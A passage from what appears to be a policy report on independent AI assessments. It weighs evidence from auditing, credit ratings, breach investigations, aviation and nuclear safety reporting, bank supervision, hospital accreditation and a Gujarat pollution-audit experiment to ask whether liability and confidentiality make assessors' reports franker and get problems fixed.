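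The Act exposed the agencies in other ways too, for example by making it easier to begin a fraud claim against an agency that had recklessly failed to investigate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared US corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act. Afterwards, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings. Downgrades also moved market prices less, which suggests that investors learned less from them. The study found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate.

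This looks like the defensive behaviour that worried critics of auditors' liability, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the study counted a low rating as a "false warning" if the borrower did not default within a year. Most borrowers with low ratings survive a year, so many of these ratings may have been reasonable. Second, the Act covered all the agencies at once, soon after a crisis in which people had blamed them for excessive optimism, which could also have made them cautious. The study attributes the caution to concern for reputation. The caution was stronger in industries where a smaller rival, Fitch, had little market share and the two leading agencies had more reputation to protect, a pattern that liability alone would not obviously produce.

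### The Capital One ruling

Auditors and rating agencies are mainly at risk of claims that they missed something. After a cyberattack, the findings in an investigator's report often put the client at legal risk.

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Companies use two exceptions to protect an investigator's report. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with an expert the lawyer hires to help. Work-product protection covers documents someone prepared because they expected a lawsuit.

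Capital One, a bank, relied on the second. In March 2019 someone stole personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank discovered the theft in July and hired a law firm the next day. The law firm then engaged Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction and to deliver its report to them.

But the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services. Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020) dates the bank's relationship with Mandiant to November 2015 and notes that the report went to four federal regulators and an accounting firm. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020) notes that it also went to the board and about 50 employees outside the legal department.

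Customers sued and asked for the report. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over on 26 May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June. Both judges asked whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and the bank could not show that the report would have been different. The bank had at first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The district judge treated the report's wide circulation as further evidence that the bank needed it for business.

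Capital One warned that the order would push companies to hire investigators who did not know their systems. The judge answered in a footnote that for the legal work, a company could use different investigators or give the same ones a different task.

Other courts reached similar results. Wilson Sonsini's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021) describes an order against a law firm sued by a client after hackers made his confidential information public. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* suggests that one reason more companies now face such demands is California's privacy law, which allows $100 to $750 in damages for each person affected. A theft of data on 200,000 Californians could cost $20 million to $150 million. Dissent (2025), who runs the website DataBreaches.Net, relays Greenberg Traurig's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications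 with investigators.

### Investigators told not to write

Lawyers responded by making sure there was less to hand over. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, held between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers who handled breaches always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

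By the lawyers' own account, the Capital One ruling made written reports less common. One said he had obtained them about 75% of the time before the ruling and went without them at least 75% of the time afterwards. Another said he had received none since.

The lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", which may do little harm and could even make a report clearer. Other edits removed substance. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable.

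Written recommendations were a particular worry because, if an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a later victim can use the other six as evidence of negligence. Some lawyers had investigators give their advice orally instead. But an investigator said that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block, and the person who hears the advice may leave before anyone acts on it. Technical staff also lose a document they could have used to support requests to their managers for money.

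Suppose criminals steal refunds from shops that use Larkspur's agent, and Larkspur's lawyers hire an investigator. The first draft might read:

> Someone switched off the $50 approval limit for 21 days in August. Nobody noticed, because the system sends no alert. Larkspur should add an alert and require two people to approve any change to the limit.

The lawyers might cut everything but the report's first sentence. That sentence would still be true and would still hurt Larkspur in court, but engineers who read it would not learn why the problem lasted three weeks or how to prevent another.

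The missing reports also bias the evidence available to others. Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when a company with good defences was breached anyway, and least willing when security had been terrible. An insurer that collected the existing reports would therefore see too many well-defended companies and might underestimate the value of basic precautions. Even the reports that exist may not reach insurers, because lawyers fear that sharing them will forfeit privilege.

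The interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, as the authors acknowledge. But they included lawyers at 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so the practices are not confined to a few unusual lawyers. The interviewees also had commercial interests. Investigators sell reports and follow-up work, and specialist lawyers get business by telling companies that only a lawyer can keep an investigation secret. Investigators who depend on those lawyers for referrals have little reason to insist on a report.

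Woods told The Stack that the extreme form of the practice is much less common in the United Kingdom, where litigation over breaches matters less. He added that some lawyers are trying to import the American model. The comparison is one researcher's impression, but it supports the idea that fear of lawsuits is an important reason companies avoid written reports.

### Assessments made before anything goes wrong

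Most AI assessments happen before an accident, so they more closely resemble the security tests that companies commission before a breach. Courts rarely protect these tests from disclosure. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits, a judge ruled that they were a normal part of running the business, even though Premera's lawyers had supervised them.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that companies kept commissioning such tests anyway. Most of the people they interviewed thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risk of helping a future opponent in court. One lawyer reasoned that an assessment is unlikely to identify the weakness that later lets an attacker in.

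Even so, one lawyer said that assessments were often "toned down" and that particularly negative ones never reached the client. Another told a security firm to leave a terrible report as a draft. The lawyers argued that security firms exaggerate problems to sell more services, which is probably true sometimes. But a lawyer who cannot judge the technical risk may remove important warnings along with the exaggerations.

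Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for a company's response to a breach. The company would keep the privilege even if it shared the documents with insurers or regulators. In return, it would have to preserve and disclose specific evidence, such as server logs. They would not extend the privilege to assessments made before a breach, because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure was seriously harming those assessments. The proposal would let investigators explain a failure frankly without hiding the facts from victims. Victims would, however, have to pay their own experts to interpret the logs.

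Today's General Counsel's *Protecting Privileged Forensic Reports* recommends writing two separate reports, a remedy that needs no new law. This can produce a useful business report, provided the frank analysis does not all go into the lawyers' version. Few of the lawyers interviewed thought parallel investigations were common.

### Required disclosures about difficult judgements

Regulators can also try to get authors to disclose more by requiring them to describe the hardest parts of their work. The UK has required this in the audit reports of many listed companies since 2013. The US followed in 2019 with "critical audit matters", which are important issues that called for especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. For example, an auditor might explain why a company's unfinished contracts were hard to value.

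Critics expected auditors to use standard wording that no lawyer could use against them. The best-known British studies test this indirectly, by measuring whether investors learned anything from the expanded reports. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that had to have the expanded reports with companies that did not, and found no significant difference in how investors reacted. *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) also found that the reports gave investors no useful new information, and concluded that investors already knew about most of the risks.

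That is a less damning explanation than standard wording. A paragraph can be specific to one company and still give investors no new information if the company described the same risk months earlier. Markets are also a demanding test of whether a paragraph is informative, since professional investors read everything a listed company publishes. A retailer considering Larkspur's agent has no comparable sources, so it could learn a great deal from an honest paragraph on what was hard to test.

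### Which exposure an AI assessor faces

The strongest evidence that liability makes authors warn more comes from those who could have to pay for missing a problem. Evidence that it makes them write less is strongest for investigations whose reports could be used against the client. An AI assessor can face both situations at once. A retailer may sue the assessor for overlooking a way to steal refunds, and may also use the faults it did record to sue Larkspur.

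The second risk probably has more influence at present. No reader is known to have sued an AI assessor. A developer, however, is the obvious defendant after an accident, and it often has a say in what the assessor writes. The cybersecurity interviews are therefore a better guide to AI reports than the audit studies, especially for investigations like METR's work at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face.

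If lawsuits against assessors became common, AI assessors would probably warn more, but their warnings might be less useful than auditors'. A going-concern warning has a defined subject and a time limit. It also annoys the client, which discourages auditors from giving one to everybody. An AI assessor has no standard warning of this kind and could protect itself with a sentence that offends nobody:

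> The agent may have weaknesses that our tests did not reveal.

This is true of every product. A more useful warning would give the retailer something to act on:

> We did not test the agent with the approval limit switched off. We expect losses to be much larger without it, and advise retailers to leave it on.

The second warning is riskier to write, because a retailer could later ask why the assessor had not tested something it considered so important. Without settled standards, the assessor cannot be sure that a court would accept its answer. This kind of uncertainty seems to make people disclose less. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers became more secretive after the Capital One ruling, partly because they could no longer predict which reports a judge would protect from disclosure.

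The accounting evidence is also hard to apply to AI. Companies fail often enough for researchers to count false alarms, but nobody has a similar record for AI. If an assessor warns that a model could help someone make a weapon and nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong, the developer may have acted on it, or no one may have tried. A court or a researcher would therefore struggle to tell a cautious assessor from a defensive one.

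The contract can prevent some of the silence if Larkspur's assessor has it require a written report, with recommendations, before anyone knows what the tests will find. The assessor should also be wary of working for Larkspur's lawyers. Capital One lost partly because it had shown Mandiant's report to so many people, and an assurance report is meant to be shared. If Larkspur wants a confidential investigation to prepare for a lawsuit, it can commission one separately, but it should not then tell retailers that an outside assessor has examined the agent.

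## Whether confidential reports reveal more problems and get them fixed

People who want assessments kept confidential claim that companies and their staff admit to more problems when the public can't read about them, and that someone then fixes those problems. These claims need separate evidence because the first can be true without the second. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its examiners had 31 unresolved findings on file, which the bank's customers were not allowed to see.

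It also matters what a scheme hides. Some hide only the name of the person who reported a problem, while others hide the entire report.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, which had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

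The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds it, but NASA runs it. The pilots' association AOPA explains that this separates the people who report lapses from the officials who enforce the rules.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. NASA removes anything that identifies a person or company before it adds an account to a public database. Most confidential AI assessments instead name the developer and withhold the details.

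Reporters get two protections. First, under the regulation that NASA (2016) reproduces, the FAA will not use a report to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, when the FAA learns about the mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot did not break the rule deliberately and meets the conditions that NASA (2017) lists. These include sending the report within 10 days and having no violations in the previous five years.

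NASA received over 106,000 reports in 2023 and more than two million in total, and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Pilots probably wouldn't have volunteered so many mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. But the numbers don't show how much of the reporting is due to confidentiality, because the immunity began at about the same time. A pilot who fears a penalty has a good reason to report even a trivial error, much as an auditor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to add a warning.

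The evidence that reports get problems fixed is weaker. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but it sends alerts to those who could act, such as an airport or a manufacturer. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) put the likely number of alerts that year at 243, or about one for every 440 reports. AOPA credits some reports with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight, but the FAA had to use its authority to make that rule binding.

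NASA has also struggled to keep up with the reports. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but they contacted the reporter, wrote a summary and added it to the public database for only 20% of reports. A pilot's account of a confusing runway sign does little to help other pilots if it isn't processed in this way.

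### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO discloses much less than NASA does. Its teams evaluate each plant against standards above the legal minimum, and the public does not see the results.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes who received INPO's plant evaluations. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months and sent the reports to its members, which are the companies that run the plants, and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that those companies sponsor. The companies that insured plants against claims from the public did not receive them. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives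 and two presidents of member companies. A plant manager with a bad evaluation therefore answered to a boss whose peers might know about it.

INPO gave GAO several reasons for secrecy. Staff would be less open with its evaluators if the public could read the results. A company facing public criticism would become defensive, and might aim only to meet the legal requirements instead of trying to exceed them. The reports also concentrate on shortcomings, measured against very high standards, so they could make a safe plant look dangerous. These reasons are plausible, but INPO was defending its own methods, and GAO did not test its claims.

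Keeping INPO's criticism confidential did not guarantee that a plant would act on it. Joseph Rees describes the worst case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO. INPO's evaluators had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes they wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the operating company's directors that their managers were still not dealing with the problem, and the two most senior executives soon left. Pressure from other companies seems to have helped, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

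Since August 1990, the NRC has required its inspector at each plant to read INPO's evaluation and record having done so. It introduced this rule after members of Congress complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing some of INPO's reports on it. Inspectors may not keep or copy the evaluation, or base regulatory action on it, but they must check that the company has separately reported every significant safety problem to the NRC, as the law requires. INPO can therefore keep its opinions confidential without hiding serious dangers from the regulator.

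The public still lost some information under this arrangement. INPO also writes reports on events at individual plants that could happen elsewhere. Over two years, the NRC dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. One concerned relief valves whose incorrect settings could disable a safety system. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in 16 of those it would otherwise have published. Much of the factual information about the events was public anyway, because plants have to report them. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

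The NRC also did less checking of its own for a while. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. The following year it cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO by 1991, but a regulator with a tight budget may be tempted to let a confidential scheme replace its own checks.

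After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### The testimony that a court asked for

A lawsuit over INPO's event reports nearly tested whether secrecy makes people more candid. In 1984 a campaign group, Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused because INPO had supplied its copies on condition that they stay private. INPO's analysts relied on candid comments from plant employees, and the NRC argued that publication would stop them.

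The case went back and forth for eight years. In 1991 three appeal judges asked for testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. This was the right evidence to seek, because until then the courts had mostly heard from the organisations that wanted secrecy. But the full court withdrew that decision before anyone testified.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven to four. The majority held that commercial information someone voluntarily gives the government is confidential if its owner would not normally publish it. They considered it "common sense" that people will stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidences, so the court no longer needed the employees' testimony.

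The campaigners objected that an agency and an industry could now avoid publicity by agreeing that companies would volunteer information the agency could have demanded. They alleged that the NRC had planned to require more reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, wrote in dissent that a company could make information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom.

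The Supreme Court replaced this test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute*, and the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains the change to government agencies. The campaigners' objection also applies to AI, because a government that accepts voluntary reports on AI models, as the US now does, may receive information that it could have required by law and published.

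### Findings that bank examiners kept private

Bank examiners have legal powers that NASA and INPO lack, and banks must let them in. The examiners also keep their findings and ratings confidential, so their work is a good test of whether a powerful reader is enough to get problems fixed.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised it, then published a review of its own work, along with more than two dozen documents that it would normally have kept secret. The bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings, three times the average for similar banks. Twelve of them called for immediate attention. The Federal Reserve's account of its supervision gives the dates:

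| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2021 | Supervisors rate the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay out cash on demand, as "strong", the highest grade |
| 2 November 2021 | They issue six findings on weak liquidity management |
| 31 May 2022 | They issue three findings for immediate attention, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| 17 August 2022 | They cut the overall rating to "less than satisfactory", but still rate liquidity "satisfactory" |
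| 1 December 2022 | Staff warn senior officials that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion since January |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails with all six liquidity findings open and an enforcement agreement still in draft |

The examiners reported many problems, so lack of candour was not the main failure, although they underestimated the danger of relying on a narrow group of depositors. The bank had more than 16 months to deal with the six liquidity findings. One of them concerned its plan for raising cash in an emergency, and the bank had only partly fixed that plan when it needed it.

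Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. They considered a lower rating in late 2021 but decided they could not yet support it, because their colleagues had called the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in 2023 that its inspector general had found a similar problem at 35 smaller banks that failed between 2009 and 2011, where many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late.

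A second review reached a different conclusion about the cause. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, hired the consulting firm Starling to re-examine the failure and announced its first results in September (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that Starling blames a culture of risk aversion and unclear responsibility for decisions rather than deregulation, which the 2023 review had partly blamed. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned Starling's independence because of its apparent links to the official who designed that deregulation. Bowman had voted for the deregulation. The 2023 review was not independent either, since the Federal Reserve was examining itself. But both reviews found that supervisors knew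 about important weaknesses and did not act on them effectively, and neither group of reviewers had an obvious reason to exaggerate that.

Fifteen of the 31 findings were more than a year old when the bank failed. If the Federal Reserve had published every finding that remained open after 12 months, the six on liquidity would have appeared in November 2022, four months before the collapse. The bank's managers would have known that date a year in advance, which might have persuaded them to fix the weaknesses. But depositors might instead have read that the bank was bad at planning for withdrawals and withdrawn their money. The risk of such a run is the best reason for secrecy in banking, and it has no close equivalent in AI. A hospital that learns of a flaw in a diagnostic model can stop using the model without making the flaw worse for anyone else.

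We also can't infer from one failed bank how often confidential supervision fails. When examiners quietly persuade a bank to fix something, the public never hears about it, which makes it hard to judge changes in supervision. Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (February 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve planned to abandon some outstanding warnings that did not fit its new focus on immediate financial risks. Those warnings may be trivial, as Bowman's supporters would expect, but outsiders can't check without knowing what they were.

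### Hospital inspections that stayed secret

Most US hospitals qualify for payments from Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, by passing a private accreditor's inspection. The hospitals pay the accreditors, and the inspection reports are generally not public.

In April 2017 the agency that runs Medicare proposed to make accreditors post each inspection report online within 90 days of giving it to the hospital. ProPublica's *Accreditors Can Keep Their Hospital Inspection Reports Secret, Feds Decide* reports that the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, objected that publication would damage its cooperation with hospitals and so harm patients. Other critics feared that the public would misunderstand the inspections and avoid some hospitals unfairly, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. They also pointed out that the agency did not publish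 all its own inspection reports that quickly.

The agency withdrew the proposal in August for legal reasons, not because of these arguments, so the government never decided whether secrecy was good for patients. Healthcare Facilities Today's *CMS drops proposal to make survey reports public* (2017) quotes the agency's explanation that the Social Security Act forbids it to disclose the reports or force accreditors to do so. Making accreditors post them could have looked like a way around that ban.

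Some evidence suggests that confidentiality did not make the accreditors thorough. In 2014 state inspectors visited 103 hospitals within 60 days of an accreditor's inspection and found 41 serious deficiencies, 39 of which the accreditors had missed. Some of the problems may have been new, and state inspectors may have judged the same conditions more strictly, but those explanations are unlikely to cover nearly all the cases. The accreditors could be frank with hospitals because their reports were not public, but the hospitals were also customers who could choose another accreditor next time.

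### Publishing only what the firm does not fix

The threat of publication gives US audit firms a reason to fix problems in their quality controls. The PCAOB, their regulator, inspects each firm and writes a report in two parts. The public part describes faults in individual audits without naming the clients. The other part, which is initially confidential, criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its staff. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB publishes these criticisms only if the firm doesn't fix the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

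Delayed publication can give a company a stronger reason to act than either immediate publication or permanent secrecy. Suppose news of a weakness in its refunds agent would cost Larkspur $1 million in sales, and a repair would cost $500,000. If the assessor publishes at once, Larkspur loses the sales whatever it does. Announcing a repair later might win back $400,000 of them, which is less than the repair costs. If the assessor never publishes, a repair saves no sales at all. But if the assessor publishes only when Larkspur misses a deadline, a repair on time saves the full $1 million. (The example leaves out losses from fraud, which would give Larkspur some reason to repair the agent in every case.)

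The threat of publication works only if publication harms the audit firm. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that firms lost market share after the PCAOB published such criticisms. It is harder to show that the threat improves audits, because every firm the PCAOB inspects faces it, so researchers have no similar firms without the threat to compare them with.

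The closest evidence is about inspections as a whole. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The threat of publication, the public part of the report, or just the knowledge that an inspector might open the files may have contributed to this difference.

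The PCAOB can publish its criticisms long after a firm's deadline for fixing them. It gave Deloitte its criticisms in May 2008 and published them in October 2011, almost three and a half years later. A firm has 12 months to make its changes, and the PCAOB then takes time to decide whether they were good enough. Companies that hired Deloitte in the meantime had no warning. Readers also never learn about problems that a firm fixed on time, so they can't distinguish a firm that fixed 20 problems from one that had none.

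An AI developer could replace a model several times in three and a half years. A contract for AI would need a shorter deadline and a quick way to decide whether the developer has met it. Larkspur's might be:

> Larkspur has 60 days from the final report to fix each weakness in Annex 2. The assessor will retest the agent within the next 14 days and publish a description of any weakness that remains, without details that would help an attacker. Withdrawing the agent from sale counts as a repair only if Larkspur also stops existing customers from using it. The assessor will publish the number of weaknesses that Larkspur fixed on time. It may warn retailers at once about a weakness that criminals are already using.

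The third sentence stops Larkspur from avoiding publication by launching a new version and leaving its old customers on the faulty one. The fourth lets readers know how many problems there were, which the PCAOB's rule does not. Under the terms Larkspur agreed to for its public report, the assessor could release a withheld passage after 60 days whether or not Larkspur had fixed the flaw. Compared with those terms, this clause gives Larkspur more reason to hurry, but retailers would learn less about what had been wrong.

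### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hospital accreditors may have missed problems more because the hospitals paid them than because their reports were confidential. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays the auditor.

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. In the second year, these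 auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Technical staff revisited some of the factories after the audits and repeated the measurements.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a factory had met a standard when it hadn't. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

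Both groups of auditors wrote for the same regulator, so readership cannot explain the difference. Frank reports that an industry credits to secrecy may instead result from how it chooses and pays the people who write them. This explanation fits INPO fairly well, because a plant operator that dislikes INPO's evaluation can't hire a competitor for the next one.

The experiment did not test what happens when reports become public, so it does not show that who reads a report makes no difference. The researchers also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. And reading a pollution meter is much simpler than judging whether an AI model would misbehave. An auditor who writes down a false number knows it is false, but an AI assessor can honestly choose the more flattering of two reasonable interpretations, and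 a repeat test might not reveal that.

Better information did not always lead to cleaner factories, either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment in which the same four researchers had the regulator inspect some of Gujarat's factories twice as often. Those factories became only slightly more likely to comply. The regulator was already good at finding the worst polluters, whom it was most willing to punish, and the extra inspections mostly found milder violations.

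### What made secrecy useful, and whether AI has it

No study here compares companies that had confidential reports with similar companies that had public ones, so the conditions below are inferences from a few cases. Some of the successes also had more than one likely cause.

| Condition | Where it mattered | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can disclose a problem without punishment | Pilots get limited immunity | Doubtful, especially since OpenAI's dismissals |
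| Somebody compares the reports and shares the lessons | NASA publishes anonymous accounts, and INPO warns other plants | Partly; METR's pilot covered four developers, but mostly avoided comparing them |
| A reader can force a repair, and does | The NRC closed Peach Bottom; bank supervisors acted too late | Partly; some boards and regulators receive reports, but have little record of acting on them |
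| Secrecy ends if the problem remains | The PCAOB publishes criticisms that firms don't fix | Rare; the contracts and laws described so far do not set such a deadline |
| The company does not choose or pay the assessor | Gujarat assigned auditors at random and paid them centrally | Mostly absent; some assessors take no fee, but developers still decide whom to admit |
| Somebody repeats a sample of the work | Gujarat's repeat measurements exposed false readings | Rare, and difficult when only one assessor has access |

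Immunity for staff would be the easiest condition to copy badly. The FAA waives a penalty against a pilot who reports their own mistake, but an AI engineer is more likely to report a mistake by the company. If a regulator promised the company immunity in return, the company could avoid penalties by reporting a danger without fixing it. It would be better to protect the engineer's job and make any leniency for the company depend on fixing the danger. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to certain officials or senior colleagues, but its list of recipients does not include outside assessors.

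INPO's peer pressure may also work less well among AI developers. INPO's founders believed that another accident at any plant could close the whole industry, and nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they gained little from another company's embarrassment. AI developers compete for the same customers. A serious accident could bring strict laws for all of them, which gives them some shared interest in safety, but a smaller failure at one company might send its customers to another. Developers would therefore have more reason than nuclear companies did to withhold their worst results from each other, even inside a confidential scheme.

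An insurer could supply some of the missing pressure to fix problems. If it received the full report and charged a higher premium for each unfixed weakness, delay would cost the developer money even without publicity. This would work only for risks that the insurer covers. The insurer would have less reason to care about a catastrophe whose cost far exceeded the policy's limit, because it would pay no more than that limit.

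Repeat checks may be the most practical condition to introduce. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let someone run the same tests on it months later. If an assessor leaves out the results of 10 of its 100 tests, whether to help the developer or through carelessness, a second assessor who repeats 20 of the 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of missing all ten. The developer would have to keep the tested version, its settings and the original test records, and agree before the work starts to admit a second assessor it did not choose.
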